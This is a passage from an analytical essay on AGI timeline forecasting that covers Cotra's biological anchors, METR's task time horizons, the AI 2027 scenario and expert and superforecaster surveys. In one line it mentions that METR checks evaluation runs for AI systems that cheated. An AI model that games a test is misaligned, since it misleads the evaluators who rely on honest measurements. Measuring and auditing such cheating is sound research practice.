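The starting point matters less as the direct evidence improves. Davidson gives the example of the next iPhone. Once Apple has announced the release date, nobody needs to estimate it by counting the years since the last one.

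## Projecting dates from computing power and measured abilities

Many forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by extending a trend. They choose a proxy, something they can measure now and expect to rise as AGI gets closer, such as the computing power that goes into the largest AI systems. They fit a trend to its past values, decide what level would amount to AGI, and find the year when the trend reaches that level. Other people can check the measurements and the trend today, but they can't check whether the chosen level is right until AGI exists.

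The roboticist Hans Moravec made a forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec estimated from studies of the retina that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He extended a graph of computing power and expected strong AI around 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. Supercomputers did reach it by then, as his trend predicted, but strong AI did not follow, so he was wrong about how much computing power would be enough.

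### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra made a much more elaborate forecast at Open Philanthropy in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). She asked when an AI project would be able to afford the computing power, or compute, to train a transformative model, meaning a single model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies of it were running. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) divides her calculation into two parts: how much compute training such a model would take with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it.

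To estimate the compute, she treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into producing one. There are several ways to count this, so she used six "anchors" and weighted each one. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. OpenAI had used about 10²³ FLOPs to train GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
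|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that learns from examples lasting up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A brain-like network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-like network with examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
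| Long horizon | A brain-like network with examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were far too low. Some of the inputs are strange. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed about as much as a nematode worm.

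The three horizon anchors, which carry most of the weight, multiply three quantities:

training compute = compute per subjective second × number of examples × subjective seconds per example.

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a reader. Cotra took the compute per subjective second from estimates of the brain, and the number of examples from studies of how much data a network of a given size needs. The length of each example, which she called the effective horizon length, is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model has improved it. One subjective second may be enough for a model that predicts the next word, but feedback on a model that learns to run research projects might take months. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one subjective second to a billion, and called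 this her largest source of uncertainty.

Cotra projected the cost by extending three trends. Better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen about a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The model gave an 8% chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

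In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Ajeya Cotra moved her median to an earlier date, about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The first reason she gave, in a list ordered roughly by importance, was a lower threshold. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because AI would then improve fast enough to do the rest. Such a model could be smaller and learn from shorter examples. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, and AI had kept improving with scale when it might have stalled.

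Cotra's response to another piece of news from 2022, the Chinchilla result, shows how much the anchors influenced her reasoning. Chinchilla showed that the best use of compute was to train smaller models on more data than people had thought. Cotra counted this as a reason for later dates, since a model the size of a brain would now need more examples. A reader objected that discovering a more efficient way to train models could only make AGI come sooner, because the old way still worked. The result increases the compute needed for AGI if AGI requires a network of a certain size, as Cotra assumed, but reduces it if AGI requires a certain level of performance, as the reader assumed.

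### Do brains tell us anything about AI?

Yudkowsky thinks estimates based on biology give very little information about when AGI will arrive. He argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. People can graph the available computing power, but knowledge is much harder to measure, and he says we know almost nothing about how much computing power AGI requires. Ignorance of any one of the three is enough to ruin the forecast. He illustrates this with his joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could calculate the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum.

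He also denies that the brain sets a lower limit on the computation needed. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do an enormous number of things at once, whereas a chip can perform billions of steps a second, one after another. A skilled designer could use methods the brain can't and might need far less computation, though designers who understand the problem poorly might need far more.

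This is a good objection to treating the anchors as measurements. But when compute grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated compute requirement may move the date only a little. The imaginary Moravec in Yudkowsky's dialogue argues that two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift his date by only about seven years. Cotra's weighted spread of anchors relies on the same fact. This defence fails if the true requirement lies outside the spread, or if researchers have enough compute but lack something else they need.

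Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most criticisms of the biological anchors model. He thinks developers almost certainly won't build transformative AI by the brute-force training the model assumes, and that compute is probably not the only obstacle. He values the model because it limits what someone can reasonably believe. On its projections, an AI project could afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing by 2060, and researchers would have had forty years to work on everything else. He puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and says he would struggle to understand anyone who put it below 25% or above 75%. For 2036, his limits are 10% and 50%.

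Karnofsky relies less on the anchors than Cotra did, because he assumes only that the compute needed is probably below some very large number. But even if compute is abundant in 2060, forty years may not be long enough to solve the problems that compute can't. He acknowledged that he judged whether they would be enough by his own sense of how surprised he would be. Davidson estimated only about a 13% chance of AGI by 2060.

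### How the inputs turned out

The blogger Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using a 2025 assessment by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress, expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year when they improved about threefold. Effective compute, meaning compute adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for about three quarters of the difference on a logarithmic scale.

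Going from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵ FLOP, somewhat above the medium-horizon anchor, requires a trillionfold increase. That takes 22 years if computing power grows 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 if it grows 10.7-fold. In 2023 Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median of 2043. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version, the date became 2030.

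Cotra based her estimate for algorithms mainly on the OpenAI study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which the compute requirement halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers can work directly on a well-defined test but not yet on transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image task was easy. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had focused on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that using single values for such inputs, instead of ranges, made the model overconfident.

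Alexander concludes that one bad estimate spoiled an otherwise impressive model. This seems too generous, because he compares the corrected date of 2030 with current opinion, not with an observed outcome. Forecasters also tend to stop adjusting their inputs once the answer looks reasonable, and in 2020 a median of 2030 might have looked unreasonable enough to make Cotra revise something else. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is harsher, arguing that estimating the compute AGI requires was the hard part of the problem and that Cotra got it seriously wrong.

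Nobody can establish that yet either. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year for six years after GPT-3, the largest training runs of 2026 used the equivalent of roughly 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This is more than the lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of the next anchor up. Anyone who agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived, and expects it to prove transformative, should conclude that the lifetime anchor was closest and that Cotra was wrong to give it only 5% weight. Those who disagree with him can conclude only that the lifetime anchor was too low.

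### METR's time horizon

Compute is only an input, and a developer can waste it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures what those systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by METR researchers, proposed the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is the time a skilled person would take, not the time the system takes, and AI is typically several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The measure is unrelated to Cotra's effective horizon length, which describes training.

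Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. METR times the tasks by paying professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were checking the task for faults.

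METR then runs each AI system six times on every task, checks for runs in which the system cheated, and fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write it as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose for illustration that b is 1 and h is 12 hours. The system would then succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, but only tasks of about seven minutes would give 99%.

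A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still consistently succeed or fail on individual tasks of that length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes and looked at its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

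In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR used a larger set of tasks and estimated horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (from 2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5's figure rose by more than 50%, although the model had not changed. In March METR corrected an error in its curve-fitting, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

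METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including many that the system fails. If a system completes nearly every task, curves with very different horizons fit the results about equally well. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to spend days on each one.

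The measured speed of the trend depends on the starting year. The 2025 paper estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 figures gave a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for models since 2024. Dror Poleg's dashboard, with data to April, shows 188 days overall and 129 since 2023. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculates that the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and about tenfold if it doubles every three and a half.

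### Objections to the graph

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis have called it misguided to predict future AI from METR's graph. Nathan Witkin, a research writer at New York University, has gone further, arguing that the graph should not change anyone's views at all. METR concedes a good deal to its critics, including that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires, whom it compares to new employees or freelancers, lack the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

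If every human time is three times too long, the forecast is off by less than a year. The true horizons are a third of the published ones, but the doubling time stays the same, so the trend reaches any given level 1.6 doublings later. That is 140 days at the fast rate and 310 at the slow one. An error that grew with the length of the task would be more serious, because the trend itself would be wrong. That could happen if background knowledge matters more in a month of work than in an hour.

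Critics also object that performance on software tasks is weak evidence about performance on other work. METR says it found similar exponential trends in other fields, at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A field in which the horizon is a thousand times shorter is ten doublings behind, or between two and a half and five and a half years. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest field, but METR's graph mostly covers a field in which AI is strong.

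Real jobs are also messier than METR's tasks. They involve other people, and software often can't measure the quality of the work. METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when researchers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. This is the hardest objection to answer, because METR chose tasks with clear criteria so that it could score them, and companies can train their models on that kind of task.

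METR has partly answered criticisms of the 50% threshold and the exponential curve. It says measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates to each other. It also found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. However, a trend that will eventually level off can look exponential early on, so this fit cannot rule out a ceiling.

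Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. A rise from minutes to hours on the same kind of task is evidence of progress, even if the hours are inaccurate. The inaccuracy becomes a problem when someone uses the hours to project a date for AGI.

### From twelve hours to a date

If the horizon continues to double at a constant rate, the time it takes to reach a target is

days = doubling time × log₂(target / current horizon).

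The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Target | Doublings | At 89 days each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one month's work) | 3.8 | 340 days (January 2027) | 740 days (February 2028) |
| 2,000 hours (one year's work) | 7.4 | 660 days (late 2027) | 1,450 days (early 2030) |
| 6,000 hours (three years' work) | 9.0 | 800 days (spring 2028) | 1,760 days (late 2030) |

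The same measurement therefore leads to dates almost four years apart. METR should be able to tell which column is right from future measurements, but not with its present tasks. By early October 2026, the faster trend implies a horizon of about 80 hours and the slower one about 28 hours, both well above the 16-hour limit.

Forecasters have no measurement that determines which row to use. METR counts a task as long only if people cannot split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks. Alexander doubts that AGI needs a horizon of years, because most human projects are shorter or divide into shorter parts, and a laboratory can do useful work even if its employees leave within a year. But departing employees usually have colleagues who remember what they were trying to do, and a company made up only of systems with short horizons might have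 no one who remembers.

The projected date also depends on how reliable the AI must be. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that AI would take about four years to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks, assuming that the length of tasks it can complete doubles every 170 days. The essay gives this estimate with low confidence because growth in compute will probably slow towards the end of that period, while AI that can do a month's work might speed up AI research.

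The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has built this choice of target into a larger model that forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. An Automated Coder is AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasters choose the time horizon such a system would need and use it to set how much effective compute the system requires. The model thus combines METR's measurements with Cotra's approach, but it bases the compute requirement on a judgement about the required horizon instead of on the human brain.

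In the group's April 2026 update, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. In the table above, that change alone brings the date forward by 140 days at the faster rate and 310 at the slower one. The full model will give a different figure because it doesn't assume a constant doubling time. Kokotajlo may well have had good reasons for the change, but he based neither horizon on observations of an automated coder. His colleagues can also reach different dates from the same data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives his median for full automation of coding as 2029 and his co-author Eli Lifland's as the early 2030s.

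A forecaster with an accurate date for the Automated Coder would still have to estimate how long it takes to get from automated programming to AGI, whether that means AI that can do most economically valuable work or every task. Sarma and colleagues think compute trends have real predictive value because hardware economics and large investments drive them. They suggest revising plans when AI reaches milestones such as completing software projects lasting several weeks without help. A planner can use a milestone like that without deciding how many hours of work an AI must be able to complete to count as AGI.

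### If the trend breaks

The horizon trend became steeper around 2024, when companies began to let models use more compute while working on an answer. It could also flatten, and many people would take that as proof that AGI is far away.

Anyone interpreting a slowdown in AI progress would first have to rule out a measurement problem, since METR's results could level off simply because its tasks are too short. They would then have to check what had happened to compute. If governments restricted the largest training runs, or companies ran short of money or chips, progress could slow for reasons unrelated to the technical difficulty of AGI. Such a slowdown would even fit Cotra's assumption that compute drives progress.

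A halt in the horizon's rise would be more informative if compute kept growing as before and METR had tasks long enough to measure the best systems. It would count against the view that AGI needs only more of what companies already do, and make it more likely that AGI needs an idea no one has had yet. Forecasters would then need something like Davidson's method to estimate how long people would take to find that idea.

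## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Cotra had to judge how much weight to give each anchor, and Kokotajlo had to judge how long a task an automated coder must complete. Most published dates for AGI depend even more on their authors' judgement, so it matters whether people who work on AI judge such dates better than everyone else. For years the usual answer was that they don't, but that answer was based on a misread spreadsheet.

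### The misread column

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions made since 1950 of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range. They then compared the 62 predictions by experts with the 33 by non-experts. 34% of the expert predictions and 39% of the non-expert ones placed AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. Graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical, so Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts had added nothing.

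Katja Grace, who leads the surveys of AI researchers, later found that the published dataset had no column for expertise. It did record how each forecaster had reached a date, and one of the eight possible answers was "expert authority". This answer seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons for their date and non-experts who relied on what experts had told them. According to *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), Armstrong and Sotala had probably taken it to mean that the forecaster was an expert. An AI researcher who explained his reasoning could therefore be classed as a non-expert, as Marcus Hutter was, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom was classed as an expert. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

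Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by who had made them.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were very sparse, but the groups no longer look alike, with people working specifically on AGI about four times as likely as outsiders to expect it within 10 to 25 years. We can't tell from the table which group was right.

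Sarma and colleagues still repeat the original claim in their 2026 review for RAND, quoting the paper's statement that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. Language models drafted most of that review, and researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The claim is in the original paper's abstract, so a person could easily have copied it too. The researchers checking the text could have found a warning in AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), from Grace's research group, which had already called the finding doubtful because of errors in the analysis.

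### What is left of the paper

Several of the paper's findings don't depend on the misread column. The forecasters often disagreed by fifty years, so many of them must be wrong by decades. But as AI Impacts points out, predictions taken together can be informative even when most of them are far off.

Both groups often chose dates about twenty years away, and 34 of the 95 predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead. One cynical explanation is that such a date makes the forecaster's work seem important but will not embarrass him before he retires. AI Impacts found only weak evidence of the clustering and little evidence that a bias had caused it. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check came within five years of the forecaster's expected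 death.

The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and these also tended to place AI about twenty years ahead. But a prediction made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date within 42 years, so the failed predictions were bound to be short-range, however skilled the forecasters were.

The paper's strongest argument comes from psychology and does not depend on any dates. Experts tend to judge well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters, for example, find out the next day. AGI forecasters have never had that kind of feedback, and the only clear point Armstrong and Sotala found in their favour was that people expect and tolerate errors.

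### How the surveys ask

The 95 predictions came mostly from people who had chosen to publish a date, while surveys also reach researchers who would never have done so. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of HLMI by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. The poll defined HLMI as able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a much lower bar than the "every task" of Grace's surveys. Sarma and colleagues attach both definitions to Grace's 2023 figures, in different chapters, so readers who want to compare the polls have to check the original questions.

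Grace's group has now run its survey four times. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

| Survey | Even odds of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast number of years until HLMI, shown in the last column, fell by 27 over eight years. It would not have changed if researchers had kept placing HLMI a fixed distance ahead, as in the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away. The latest figure, 18 years, is within the range that was so common in Armstrong and Sotala's data, so the next few rounds will test the joke better than the last four did.

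The biggest change came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. ChatGPT came out between them and probably changed many minds. But the group also began recruiting authors from six publication venues instead of two, so part of the change may come from who answered.

The date also depends on how the survey asks for it. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes two versions of the HLMI question. Some respondents name the years by which the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. Others give the chance that it will exist within fixed periods, such as ten or twenty years. Both versions should produce the same forecasts, but in earlier rounds people who named years gave earlier dates than people who gave probabilities. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the group keeps every version because the answers are sensitive to wording, which a single version would not reveal.

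Both versions produce three pairs of a year and a probability from each person. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that analysts must use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's three points and to combine the curves. The survey's published figures come from averaging the curves. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2040 and another gives it 10%. The average reaches 50% in 2040, so that becomes the combined date, even though neither researcher thinks the chance by then is 50%. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 comes from combining 1,714 answers in this way.

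Asking about jobs instead of tasks has a much larger effect. The gap between HLMI and the full automation of labour was 69 years in the 2023 survey and still 56 years in 2024, with full automation expected in 2098. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked whether respondents really expected people to have machines that did everything better and leave them unused for generations. Probably few do. Different people answer the two questions, and those asked about occupations start by considering particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. They may picture obstacles that don't occur to someone asked about "every task". Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey say the reason for the gap is unclear.

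A reader who wants a date for AGI from these surveys therefore has to decide which question AI researchers understood better. Newspapers quote the 2042 figure more often, but researchers did not necessarily consider it more carefully. The trend is more reliable than either date, because the questions have stayed nearly the same and both dates have moved earlier in each of the last two rounds.

The latest survey is also less representative than its size suggests. The group wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies (about 10%) and analysed 1,580 of them. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the survey recruits from. The answers were more than 18 months old when the group published them, so they don't reflect what researchers learned in 2025 and 2026.

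### Forecasts that have come due

All these dates are still in the future, but forecasters have also answered many shorter-range questions about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Superforecasters have outstanding records on short-range questions, usually about politics and world events. Participants made forecasts alone, then spent months in teams trying to change each other's minds. Most of the questions concerned disasters many decades away, but some had answers within three years.

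The institute scored those near-term questions in 2025. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress on several tests, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6%. Google DeepMind's system reached that standard in July 2025 with 35 points out of 42. Across the near-term questions on all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

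FRI now runs a standing panel on AI in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. This allows a proper version of the comparison Armstrong and Sotala meant to make, and here the groups do differ. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expected 10%. The experts also expected driverless cars to make 20% of rideshare trips by then, while the public expected 12%.

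In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, and several from elsewhere, with what has happened. Some of the forecasts are his own, since he joined the panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 40% at end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
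| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

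Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel on both tests, so the typical panel member was even further off. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and that AI experts did somewhat better. He thinks only company leaders were mostly too optimistic.

He gives two reasons for his own errors. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 he didn't know whether this would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Because growth compounds, such a guess can be far off. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows eightfold in 21 months, while one that doubles every four months grows about 38-fold.

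His other mistake was to treat percentage points as equal steps. A system that goes from 2% to 4% on a test has doubled its score. If it keeps doubling, it will next reach 8% and then 16%, but someone who counts in points will expect 6% and then 8%. Scores cannot keep doubling as they near 100%, but many tests interest forecasters most while scores are still low.

Todd took part in the debate he is assessing. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype. A finding that nearly everyone was too cautious helps to vindicate him. To his credit, he reports his own errors. Two of his five formal panel forecasts missed, both because they were much too low. He also admits that he may have overestimated revenue when he predicted $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026.

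The choice of measures probably matters more than any personal bias. Test scores and AI revenue rose quickly, so anyone who expected fast progress does well on those measures. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. Someone who defines AGI by its economic effects will find less evidence in this record that forecasters underestimated progress.

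Forecasts about famous mathematical problems are also hard to judge. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. The median expert on FRI's panel gave a 20% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a highly complex problem by 2030. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium problem, but mathematicians have not yet confirmed the proof. If they do, the first forecast will have been wrong by 28 years, but the second will not necessarily have been a mistake, because well-calibrated forecasters sometimes give low probabilities to events that happen.

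### AI 2027 and the company leaders

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains many predictions with dates. The AI Futures Project has graded them by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario. For the 2025 predictions, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. Todd cites a later assessment by the group that put the figure at 70% to 90%.

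If events move at 70% of the scenario's pace, one that it placed in April 2027, two years after publication, would come in about February 2028. At 90%, it would come in the summer of 2027. These delays are small so far, and most other forecasts of the time look worse. But the average pace combines overestimates and underestimates. For example, the scenario had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at about $65 billion. The scenario's authors are also grading their own predictions, and they had to choose which ones to count and how to convert each into a pace.

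The scenario's most dramatic predictions, that AI will take over AI research and improve very quickly, are for dates that have not yet arrived. A forecaster could be nearly right about 2025 and 2026 and completely wrong about that step. The scenario was also presented as roughly the most likely course of events, but its writers' median dates were later, so somewhat slower progress than it describes is close to what they expected.

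Company leaders have made bolder claims with less detail. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks public predictions about AI, counts five that have been settled, and four of them missed:

- Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025;
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
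- the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The only successful prediction was the Olympiad gold medal. The list is short, and the site picks the most attention-getting predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Its verdicts are also debatable. Altman had written only that agents "may" join the workforce, which is nearly impossible to get wrong. Musk's prediction, like Amodei's about AGI, had no agreed test.

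Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He writes that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well. This is a generous standard, because it allows a prediction to take up to three times as long as forecast. If the same factor applied to longer forecasts, Hinton's 2016 prediction, which allowed five years, would have until 2031 to come true.

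How we should read a leader's AGI forecast depends greatly on whether leaders tend to be late by a fixed amount or by a multiple of the time they predicted. Suppose an executive says in 2026 that AGI is five years away. If he is late by at most a year, it will arrive by 2032. If he is late by up to a factor of three, it could arrive as late as 2041. A six-month prediction that takes eighteen months to come true is both a year late and off by a factor of three, so we can't tell from a record of short predictions which pattern is right.

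### From test scores to AGI dates

FRI found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on the tournament's near-term questions and how worried they were about long-term risks to humanity. This is some indirect evidence on whether the people who forecast test scores best are also the best judges of when AGI will arrive.

This is weaker evidence than it may seem. The tournament's main long-range questions were about catastrophe and extinction, and people who agree on when AGI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe. Few questions had come due, so luck affected everyone's scores. Participants who are all fairly skilled will also differ little in accuracy, which makes any relationship between short-range scores and long-range forecasts hard to detect. The result doesn't support choosing long-range forecasters by their short-range scores, but it doesn't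 show that those scores are worthless either.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about the tournament, in which superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion. They add that AI researchers know the subject but have little training in forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem, and that no evidence shows whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill matters more for predicting AGI.

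The record since 2022 is also a weak test of skill because most of the AI questions came out the same way, with progress faster than forecasters expected. Someone who always guessed high would have scored well on those questions without understanding AI. The outcomes also share causes, such as more computing power and better training methods, so five correct forecasts of test scores may be little better evidence of skill than one. A slowdown would help to separate skill from optimism, because forecasters who always expect fast progress would fail to predict it.

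Test scores may also stop reflecting the abilities they are supposed to measure. Sarma and colleagues point out that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, but disclosed this only when it announced a new model's score. They don't claim that OpenAI trained on the answers. But companies choose which tests to work on, and a forecaster may predict those choices correctly without learning much about general intelligence.

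Direct experience with AI doesn't guarantee good judgement either. In a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have since improved, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between what the programmers believed and what METR measured is still a reason to be careful with experts' impressions.

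When a short-range forecast misses, how far a forecaster should move her AGI date depends on how she arrived at it. If she extended the trend in test scores, then scores that rise faster than she expected should bring her date forward. If she thinks AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, or she is forecasting the effect on employment, a high score on FrontierMath gives her less reason to change her date. But she should have to say in advance which results would change her mind, because otherwise she can dismiss every test as irrelevant once AI has passed it.

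Two answers in the 2024 survey suggest that many researchers had not connected their short-range and long-range views. They expected machines to do every task better than people by 2042 but didn't expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until 2054. These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because a machine could surpass every mathematician and still fail to solve a problem that no person has solved. The averages may also hide differences between groups of respondents. But a twelve-year gap is odd, and someone who had thought about both questions together would probably have put the dates closer to each other.

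### Who makes forecasts, and what they gain

People who think AGI is impossible rarely work on building it. AI Impacts estimated in 2015 that this selection makes the median predicted date about two decades earlier in groups such as AGI researchers. It expected voluntary public statements to skew earlier by less than a further decade, because publishers are more likely to accept a prediction that AI will arrive soon than one that it will arrive in a century. Both figures are rough guesses, although Armstrong's corrected table fits the first.

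Selection makes agreement among AGI researchers weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who came to the question without a view. The optimists may still be right, since some people may have joined the field because they noticed something that others had missed. Surveys of published researchers reduce the problem but can't remove it, because those researchers also chose to work on AI.

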